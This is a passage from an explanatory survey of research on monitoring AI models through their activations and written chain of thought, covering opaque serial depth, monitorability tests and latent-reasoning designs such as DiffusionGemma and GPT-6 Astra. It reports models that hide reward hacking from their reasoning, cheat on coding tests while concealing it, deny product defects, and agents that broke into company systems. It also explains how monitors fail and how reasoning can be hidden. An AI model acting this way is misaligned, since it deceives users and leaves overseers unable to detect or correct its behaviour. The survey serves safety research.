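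These findings may not conflict. A paraphrase keeps an explanation's claims, including the false ones, so a code based on which false claim the verbalizer makes could survive paraphrasing and translation. The large autoencoders also start from real summaries, which may keep them closer to plain English. A test with an independent reconstructor would be more informative than paraphrasing alone.

### Comparing explanations with the text alone

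An auditor may learn nothing from an accurate explanation that they couldn't learn from the conversation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure progress during training. But they also report that auditing agents with access to the explanations were better than agents without access at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

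*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that decides whether a request or answer is harmful. The filter reasons in vectors instead of words, and its largest version takes 57 milliseconds per decision, compared with 792 for a similar filter that writes out its reasons. When someone wants an explanation, a small audit decoder writes one from the conversation and the filter's vectors. In the evaluation, another language model judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

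| The audit decoder receives | Acceptable, 3-billion-parameter filter | Acceptable, 8-billion-parameter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and vectors | 86.45% | 87.73% |
| Vectors only | 38.13% | 58.95% |
| Conversation only | 83.75% | 83.75% |

The vectors therefore added three to four percentage points to the decoder's result from the conversation alone. The decoder was trained to imitate shortened versions of written rationales, which encouraged it to produce explanations that look sensible. Liu and colleagues say that useful explanations do not establish causal faithfulness, and they give an example of a fluent explanation that defends a wrong decision. A decoder that justifies decisions plausibly without access to the reasoning behind them could make an audit worse by making wrong decisions look well founded.

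### Training the model to be checkable

Dingeto tried two ways to make autoencoders more truthful, and neither worked. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction raised the reward, but an independent check found no increase in such claims. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed details that probes could previously read.

The approach that worked, called RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have recently appeared. The model minimizes

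L = L_text + w L_facts

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_facts is the classifiers' loss and *w* sets its weight. The formula resembles that of a concept bottleneck model, but the classifiers only read the layer. All the other information can still flow past them, so the model loses little ability and the interface is not a bottleneck for the chosen facts either.

In the artificial setting, newly trained probes monitored the verbalizer's claims. The monitor flagged a claim if a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. On the standard model, every flag was correct, but the monitor caught only 27 of 733 false claims that it could in principle have checked, because the probes could seldom read the relevant facts with enough confidence. On the model trained with RECAP, the verbalizer made no false claims of this kind, and the probes could confirm all of its claims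 about the chosen facts. The improvement was thus in how much the monitor could check. The experiment covered one scenario with one random seed.

The paper also reports training Pythia-160M, a small language model, to keep 64 chosen words readable. The increase in its text loss was indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the increase was substantial.

| Test on Pythia-160M | Standard training | RECAP |
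|---|---|---|
| New probe detects a chosen word (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words the verbalizer states that are true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Probe ranks true claims above false ones (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Same, after an adversary edits the explanation | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Same, for words outside the chosen list | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The adversary in the fourth row replaced true words with false ones, picking the changes that best preserved the reconstruction score. This nearly eliminated the score's penalty for false words, but it could not affect the probe, which reads the activation rather than the explanation. More than half of the words in the verbalizer's own text remained false even with RECAP, so the probe was the more trustworthy reader. The last row shows that the method helps only with facts that someone chose in advance.

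RECAP also has to be maintained during further training. Without the extra classifiers, the facts became harder to read within a few hundred steps. Ordinary probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps because the vectors had changed. A simple map from the new vectors to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Altering the monitored activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so a dishonest model could keep an accurate record at the monitored layer and do its reasoning elsewhere.

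### Use in practice

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production already use readers of this kind, which translate activations into text, though the company's interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey calls better monitoring of activations urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to catch.

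## Written reasoning as a bottleneck

A reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT) is in words, so a monitor can read it without a probe or a trained translator. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this text may reveal what a model is doing. First, because of the transformer's design, some tasks take too many steps for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even though they could manage without it, but this tendency could disappear with further training.

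### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Each layer of a decoder-only model can draw on the vectors that entered the same layer at earlier positions. Those vectors came from the layers below. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It can get from a higher layer back to a lower one only through the token the model writes, which enters the first layer at the next position.

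Suppose a task has 40 steps, each of which needs the result of the previous step and at least one layer of computation. A model with 26 layers cannot finish it in a single pass. It could do 20 steps, write down the intermediate result, and start the other 20 from there.

Any chain of steps longer than the model's stack of layers has to pass through a written token. Later positions also draw on the key-value cache, so information can reach them without being written down. But a computation that continues through the cache can only move up from the layer it has reached, so it runs out of layers however many positions it crosses.

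Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand these tokens, because models first learn to use words by predicting human text. They call this the externalized reasoning property, meaning that a transformer must use its CoT as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can read the CoT by default. A model could still write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within a single pass. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, but they treat this as an open question.

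### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can do without writing depends on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes calculating this as the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. A layer in one design may do far more than a layer in another, so counting layers would be simpler but less reliable for comparing designs.

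The three Google DeepMind researchers instead describe a network as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so operations that can run in parallel add no extra depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because adding in pairs reduces the eight numbers to four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

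The analyst then marks some points in the circuit, or nodes, as readable. For a language model, these are normally the prompt and every written token. An algorithm starts at each readable node and works backwards through its inputs, using the rule

depth(v) = own depth of v + largest depth among the inputs of v

A readable input counts as zero, so the search stops there. The opaque serial depth is the largest total for any readable node. In an ordinary transformer, the search from a written token stops at the tokens before it, so it covers only one pass through the layers.

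Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, counts as a single gate.

| Part of the network | Longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), activation (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), activation (1) | 4 |
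| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

If observers can read only the input and output, the opaque depth is 9. If they could also read the whole second hidden layer, the longest stretch between readable points would be 2 + 4 = 6. If they could read the first hidden layer instead, it would be 4 + 3 = 7.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is intractable for a real model. The published figures are upper bounds, since any circuit that computes the function gives one. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any network and make it look shallow.

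The group calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds only 8. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, since much of the growth went into wider layers. The group released a program that calculates such bounds within seconds, though its results for these models are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

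### How depth grows in different designs

The same method shows how opaque depth grows as models get larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the vectors and T_cot the number of reasoning steps. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | O(L (log T + log D)) |
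| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | O(L T_cot (log T + log D)) |
| Model with unreadable memory that persists between requests | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from token to token, so its opaque path grows with the length of the text. In latent reasoning, the model's final vector goes straight back into the first layer, with no token in between. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B took a thousand such steps, the bound would rise from 4,490 to more than four million.

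Text diffusion models revise a whole passage over several rounds. If the text between rounds counts as readable, their depth is that of a single round. That text may still explain less than a chain of thought does. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", an observer can see that the model changed its guess but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture this difference.

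### The encoder-decoder case

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition can be extended to encoder-decoder models. The following is a derivation from that definition, not a result from their paper.

Mark the source text and the written tokens as readable, and the encoder's output as unreadable. The longest path to the next token starts at the source, climbs through every encoder layer, enters the decoder by cross-attention in its first layer, and climbs through every decoder layer. Let S_enc be the depth of the encoder and S_dec the depth of the decoder. Apart from a few operations before the first cross-attention step, the opaque depth is

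S_enc + S_dec

The interface does not shorten this path merely by being there. If the encoder's output were itself readable, the search would stop at it, and the depth would fall to

max(S_enc, S_dec)

Suppose every layer has a depth of 100. A model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers then has an opaque depth of 1,200, the same as a decoder-only model with twelve layers. A readable interface between the encoder and decoder would halve that to 600. Xu and colleagues built a fast translation model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers. There, a readable interface would reduce the opaque depth only to 1,000, because ten of the twelve layers are in the encoder.

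Dividing the model into an encoder and a decoder limits what it can do with its own written reasoning, even if the interface between them isn't readable. The encoder has already finished when the model starts writing, so a computation that starts from a written token can use only the decoder's layers before the next token. That gives it a depth of 600 in the six-and-six model, compared with 1,200 in a twelve-layer decoder-only model. The encoder-decoder model loses this advantage for oversight if the system puts the written text back through the encoder, as a chatbot might do at each new turn.

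### Deciding what is readable

These results depend heavily on which nodes the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no precise definition of readability, but they suggest two ways to judge it.

One way is to test whether an observer can use the node's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. For example, researchers might slip a hint into some prompts and ask the observer which answers it influenced. A harder version searches for questions that the observer gets wrong even though the node must contain the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments of this kind by Emmons and colleagues (2025), in which language models had to use a CoT to do a task well while hiding something from a monitor, and struggled to do both. In theory, however, a transformer can hide information undetectably in ordinary-looking text, so enough training would probably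 teach it to do so.

The other way is to consider what training rewarded. If a node learned to imitate human writing, its words should mean roughly what they mean to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a natural language prior. The argument is weaker when training also rewards other things, such as correct answers in reasoning models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still expect the CoT of current reasoning models to be readable, because pretraining has shaped it much more than the reward for correct answers has, but this could change if developers scale up reasoning training.

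If a model does equally well after someone paraphrases its reasoning, it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the model may just be unfamiliar with the new wording.

An ordinary encoder's output does poorly on both standards. The grammar and word meaning that the translation probes recovered would not be enough to answer arbitrary questions, and training did not push the vectors to resemble human language. By these standards, the encoder-decoder's depth is the full S_enc + S_dec.

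### Natural-language-rooted nodes

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a node as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires the following:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that node, such as text, code or images.
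- The node can still output only the tokens it learned then, apart from a few with fixed meanings, such as a marker for the end of the text.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They also say these conditions rule out training that sends gradients back through the node as if it were one more layer of numbers to adjust. Developers normally train an encoder and decoder together by sending gradients back this way, which is another reason not to count the encoder's output as readable.

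English text can also fail the test. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder fail it if developers have strongly optimized them to encode a model's activations, because the words may then become an arbitrary code for those activations.

The two groups disagree about designs that feed a mixture of possible tokens back into the model instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call such a mixture interpretable if training has not changed, because it is made of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining did not include such mixtures. By the first standard, opaque depth is the depth of one pass, while by the second it is that depth multiplied by the number of reasoning steps.

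For a standard transformer, Redwood's version of the measure is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where *d* is the width of the vectors, *S* the length of the text, and each logarithm is rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful calculation gives 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. The main reason is that Redwood's gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so several small steps fit into one gate. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

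According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If present computing trends continue, depth would double only every three to four years.

Under the rule, a model's CoT tokens count as readable even if they turn into gibberish during reinforcement learning. The English that drifted in Lee and colleagues' translation experiment would count too. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will remain, and they recommend measuring legibility separately.

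They also describe a case where their depth measure is misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total. But each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not do any hidden planning.

Both groups calculate depth from a model's design and do not test whether deeper models reason more without writing. A large depth allows such reasoning, but training determines whether the model learns to do it.

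### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, across 24 test environments, of how much a monitor can learn from a model's CoT. The evaluations fall into three types. Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that this changed the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

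The main score is called g-mean². *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines g-mean for outcome tests as the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases the monitor catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly clears). Its square is simply their product:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores zero.

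OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, mostly because the model revealed more while thinking about its reply than in the reply itself. The models did poorly on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

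OpenAI also trained models of different sizes, varying the compute for pretraining a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The result fits the theory of opaque depth, since the larger models were deeper and could compute more between tokens. But they were also wider, so depth may not explain the result, and OpenAI trained each size only once.

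A CoT can score well without being a complete account of the model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. They therefore care about faithfulness only as far as it affects what a monitor can predict.

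Noise can distort monitorability scores. In one test, the prompt tempted a model to answer badly on purpose, and monitorability seemed to fall late in the model's training. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. For each problem, they had compared 30 answers with the temptation and 30 without it, and kept the problem if the unwanted behaviour was more common with the temptation. If the temptation has no real effect, roughly half of all problems will pass this filter by chance, and the monitor will lose points for failing to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

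Their corrected method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, too few to report a score. The group released most of the test data, and other developers have begun to use it. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its own model, Beam, matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests.

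### Training pressure on the text

Korbak and colleagues point out that training shapes a reasoning model's CoT much as it shapes the model's activations. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the CoT changes in whatever way makes good answers more likely. This may be why a CoT can contain an admission that the model would not make to a user. It also means that the reward does nothing to keep the CoT legible. In its 2025 study, OpenAI followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but warned that larger runs might differ.

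A year later, the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect signs that CoT may become harder to monitor. The first is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. It rose in base models that were better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. The second is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase it. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

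Neither sign measures monitorability directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the kind of instruction and the kind of monitoring test. A model that can write its reasoning in an unusual style on request will not necessarily conceal a plan.

Rewarding the CoT itself is riskier, because a model can learn to stop mentioning behaviour without giving it up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, contains evidence of this, according to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the reward put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, became 26% more common in the solutions,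 while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the text didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, such mentions stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence is only one small run and one comparison. Most hacks in the first run were still visible in the text at the end, but a developer who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have thought hacking was declining.

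According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. Training may still affect it indirectly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its written reasoning. A penalty for long reasoning can make the model leave out steps that a monitor needs.

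### Rewarding informative reasoning

Some researchers think training could also make written reasoning more useful to monitors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, without using a monitor's judgments. They target I(O;Z|X), the mutual information between the reasoning Z and the output O given the prompt X. This resembles the quantity in their earlier bound on ideal monitors.

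For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for one pair is

r = (1 / length of o) × log [ p(o | x, z) / average of p(o | x, z_k) ]

The average covers all the pieces of reasoning z_k written for that prompt. Suppose there are two pieces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after both, the reasoning would have made no difference and the reward would be zero. The group caps the reward for the most informative quarter, so that training concentrates on the rest.

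On its own, this reward could encourage a private code, such as beginning the reasoning with "Well" whenever the model is going to answer A and "So" whenever it is going to answer B. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a constraint that keeps the probability of each output, given the prompt and the reasoning, close to what it was in the original model. "Well" could then signal A only if it already tended to lead the original model to A. The model can still change which reasoning it writes.

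They tested the method on a small coding model that had learned to cheat and hide it from a monitor. A program counted as cheating if it passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
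| Reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. The model became more open about its cheating, but most of the drop came from it cheating less often, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues found that the model had mostly shifted towards reasoning that already led to correct code before the new training. Without the constraint, it cheated even less, but it also wrote fewer correct programs and set off far more false alarms.

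Another test used a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. Its training documents described a monitor and the threat of shutdown, but contained no examples of hidden reasoning. The new training with the constraint lowered the share of denials from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of those denials that a monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method could also undo part of the damage from training a model to reason briefly. Such training had shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The new reward then recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 23.6% on competition mathematics. Another language model scored monitorability by rating how complete and understandable the reasoning was, much as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought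 Monitorability* (2025) proposes. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they can't establish that the text reflects what the model computed.

A separate analysis tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. For the version of GPT-OSS-120B without the length training, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, which is within the margin of error. The average CoT meanwhile grew from 71 to 115 sentences.

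The method also improved monitoring based on activations. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a linear probe used activations from a partly written CoT to predict whether the model's response would be safe. The method raised the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, from 71.4% to 80.2%. One of the two text monitors also improved, from 60.5% to 70.2%, but remained less accurate than the probe.

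Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains persist after further training or apply to failures that arise naturally in stronger models. The reward also covers only information about the output, so if a model would give the same answer for a good reason or a bad one, it isn't rewarded for writing down which reason it had.

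## Architectures that carry reasoning outside the text

Rewarding informative reasoning helps a monitor only if the model does its long reasoning in text. An ordinary transformer has to write a token to get a result from its last layer back to its first, but developers can build models that send the result back in another form. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes several such designs and studies one in detail.

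### Three designs

After each pass through its layers, an ordinary model turns its last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token and looks up that token's vector, which becomes the input to the next pass. Suppose the model is translating "The bank closed early" and gives "banque" a probability of 70% and "rive" 30%. If it writes "banque", the first layer of the next pass receives the vector for "banque", which doesn't include the 30% probability of "rive".

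In latent chain of thought, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for a number of passes before it writes anything. A vector can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token. It could hold two possible translations at once, or the intermediate result of a long calculation, and an observer would see only numbers. COCONUT is one such method. Another, CODI, trains a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors.

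A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. It runs some of its layers several times in a row with the same parameters. A 40-layer model that runs its middle 30 layers twice does 5 + 2 × 30 + 5 = 70 layers of computation per token but stores the parameters of only 40. Each stretch of unwritten computation still ends at a written token, so it doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

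This last point depends on which vectors the attention steps can use. If the first run of the looped layers at a new position could use vectors from the last run at earlier positions, a computation could continue from token to token without passing through the text, as in a recurrent network. The number of loops alone is therefore not enough to work out a model's opaque serial depth.

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block over many passes. Some versions also carry vectors from each pass to the next, along with the revised tokens.

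The table compares the designs for a 40-layer model. The last column gives the number of layers a computation can go through before it reaches something readable.

| Design | What one pass hands to the next | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | A token | 40 |
| Recurrent depth, middle 30 layers run twice | A token | 70 |
| Text diffusion, 48 passes | A draft and vectors | 1,920, or 40 if both are readable |
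| Latent chain of thought, 100 passes | A vector | 4,000 |

Engels and colleagues consider it an open question whether leading models will move to latent reasoning. Written tokens discard a lot of information at every step, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. But models learn to reason in language during pretraining, and replacing that with something better would probably take much more training.

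### How DiffusionGemma writes

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, from June 2026, is a text diffusion model adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary decoder-only model. It writes up to 256 tokens at a time, on what Engels and colleagues call a canvas.

The model processes the prompt once and stores its keys and values. It fills the canvas with random tokens and then makes up to 48 passes over it. In each pass, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The model calculates a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position and samples a candidate token from it. It keeps the candidates at the positions where its predictions are most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

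Certainty is measured by entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. The model keeps positions in order of increasing entropy, as long as the entropies of the kept positions, excluding the largest, add up to at most 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.9, it would keep the first three, since 0.01 + 0.04 is 0.05. Keeping the fourth as well would bring the sum to 0.13, which is over the limit.

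The next pass receives the new canvas and also one self-conditioning vector for each position:

s = Σ_v p_v e_v

Here p_v is the probability of token *v* at that position and e_v is the token's vector, so *s* is the average of the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by probability. If the vector for "banque" were (1, 0) and the vector for "rive" (0, 1), probabilities of 70% and 30% would give *s* = (0.7, 0.3). The canvas shows only "banque", but *s* also reflects the 30% probability of "rive".

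The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, once its predictions have settled, and writes the most probable token at every position. To continue, it adds the finished text to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

### One model, two depths

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth with Google DeepMind's software, for a text length of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound |
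|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's depth is thus either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. The higher figure assumes all 48 passes. The two bounds differ by about 12,400 per additional pass, so the usual 12 to 16 passes would give a depth of roughly 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

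The canvas is text, so the uncertainty is about the vectors. Because each vector is a mixture of token vectors, a list of the most probable tokens might describe it well enough. To test this, the group kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position and made the probabilities of all the others equal, so that they carried no information. DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, both in this test and when the group kept only tokens with a probability above 3%.

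The group then examined these tokens on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted a token as explained if it matched or resembled a word of the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it. Of the tokens above 3%, more than 85% were explained even in the first passes, and most were early guesses at the final text. In the later passes, the eight most probable tokens included many unexplained ones, but by then the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven have very little probability. Engels and colleagues think these unexplained tokens may be noise but cannot rule out that they carry reasoning.

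The probabilities themselves could also carry hidden information. The test left them exact for the tokens it kept, and an exact number can carry more information than its label shows, as the scores in concept bottleneck models do. Rounding the probabilities and repeating the benchmarks would show whether the model depends on their exact values.

The lower figure also depends on counting a mixture of tokens as readable. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule for readable nodes, such mixtures don't count, so the higher figure would apply.

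### What readable snapshots leave out

Engels and colleagues also ran both models through OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, and the two scored about the same. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which normally makes monitoring harder, so the comparison may understate how readable it is.

The result excludes five of the suite's tests because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. It also includes no test of outcomes, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the only one available. More importantly, DiffusionGemma's responses filled many canvases. It completes each canvas before starting the next, so over a long response it works much like an ordinary model. Nobody has yet measured how well a monitor does when all the reasoning happens on a single canvas.

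Within a canvas, the order of the text no longer shows the order of the computation. In one example, a model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to give its answer before its reasoning. After a few passes, it favoured 9. It then filled in the square roots further down and changed the answer to 8. Someone who read only the final text might think the model had answered first and made up the reasoning afterwards, when the reasoning had corrected the answer. A model could also settle on an answer in the first pass and spend the rest writing a convincing explanation for it. A reader with a record of the passes could tell which had happened.

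The final text sometimes omits a step that the model needed, so a monitor that reads only that text would miss it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In 5, 8, 13, 21, the model needs 13 to get to 21 but has to show it as "1Gold". DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and later replaced it with "Gold".

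Even a complete set of snapshots can be hard to interpret, because a snapshot lists the likely tokens at each position but doesn't show which of them belong together. If the first position allows "La" or "Une" and the second "banque" or "rive", an observer can't tell which of the four combinations the model holds. During the question about square numbers, the model briefly held two versions of the text in about equal measure, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. These versions differed mostly in spacing, and the group found no convincing example of a model holding two texts with quite different meanings.

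Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish between understanding a model's intermediate states and understanding how it gets from one to the next. They made good progress on the states but studied the transitions only through individual cases. Monitoring the snapshots would also take a lot of compute, because with eight tokens per position and 16 passes, a monitor would have to read 128 times as much as in the final text.

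The findings may not apply to later diffusion models. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors stay close to token vectors because of how they are built. The group warns that extensive reinforcement learning or a different design could make the intermediate states much less readable.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source, a person with knowledge of the development, said the technique would make less of such models' thinking visible. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that many safety researchers had long feared a shift to "neuralese", or reasoning that people can't read. Recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

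Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his reasons. He accepted that the amount of recurrence seemed limited, but thought OpenAI would naturally increase it until the model did almost all its reasoning in vectors. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chain of thought, and would have understood much less if the agents had reasoned in vectors.

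Two of Greenblatt's colleagues raised related concerns. Buck Shlegeris pointed out that a company with a working looped model can increase the number of loops whenever it likes. Alex Mallen argued that outsiders would now have a harder time telling whether OpenAI was being safe, and that models that reason privately for long enough might develop concepts people do not understand. By then, companies would find it hard to return to models that think in natural language.

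Other researchers thought the reaction was excessive. One, who posts as xuan, compared a few loops to adding more layers, which developers do anyway, and would have worried only if the model did the equivalent of about a hundred passes before each token.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that confused reporting could set off a race towards models nobody can monitor. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. The reply reassured several critics about Astra. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had first called the news very bad, described the increase in opaque depth as minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about twice the effective layers of GPT-4 either, but saw a serious risk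 that companies would gradually add more.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the twofold increase in depth from GPT-4 to Astra is about what ordinary scaling would produce. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues estimated that depth doubles every three to four years as models grow. But Pachocki gave neither model's depth nor the method of counting, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Whether Astra's architecture is the cause

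Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that the model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. It added that if monitorability declined as much in later generations, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

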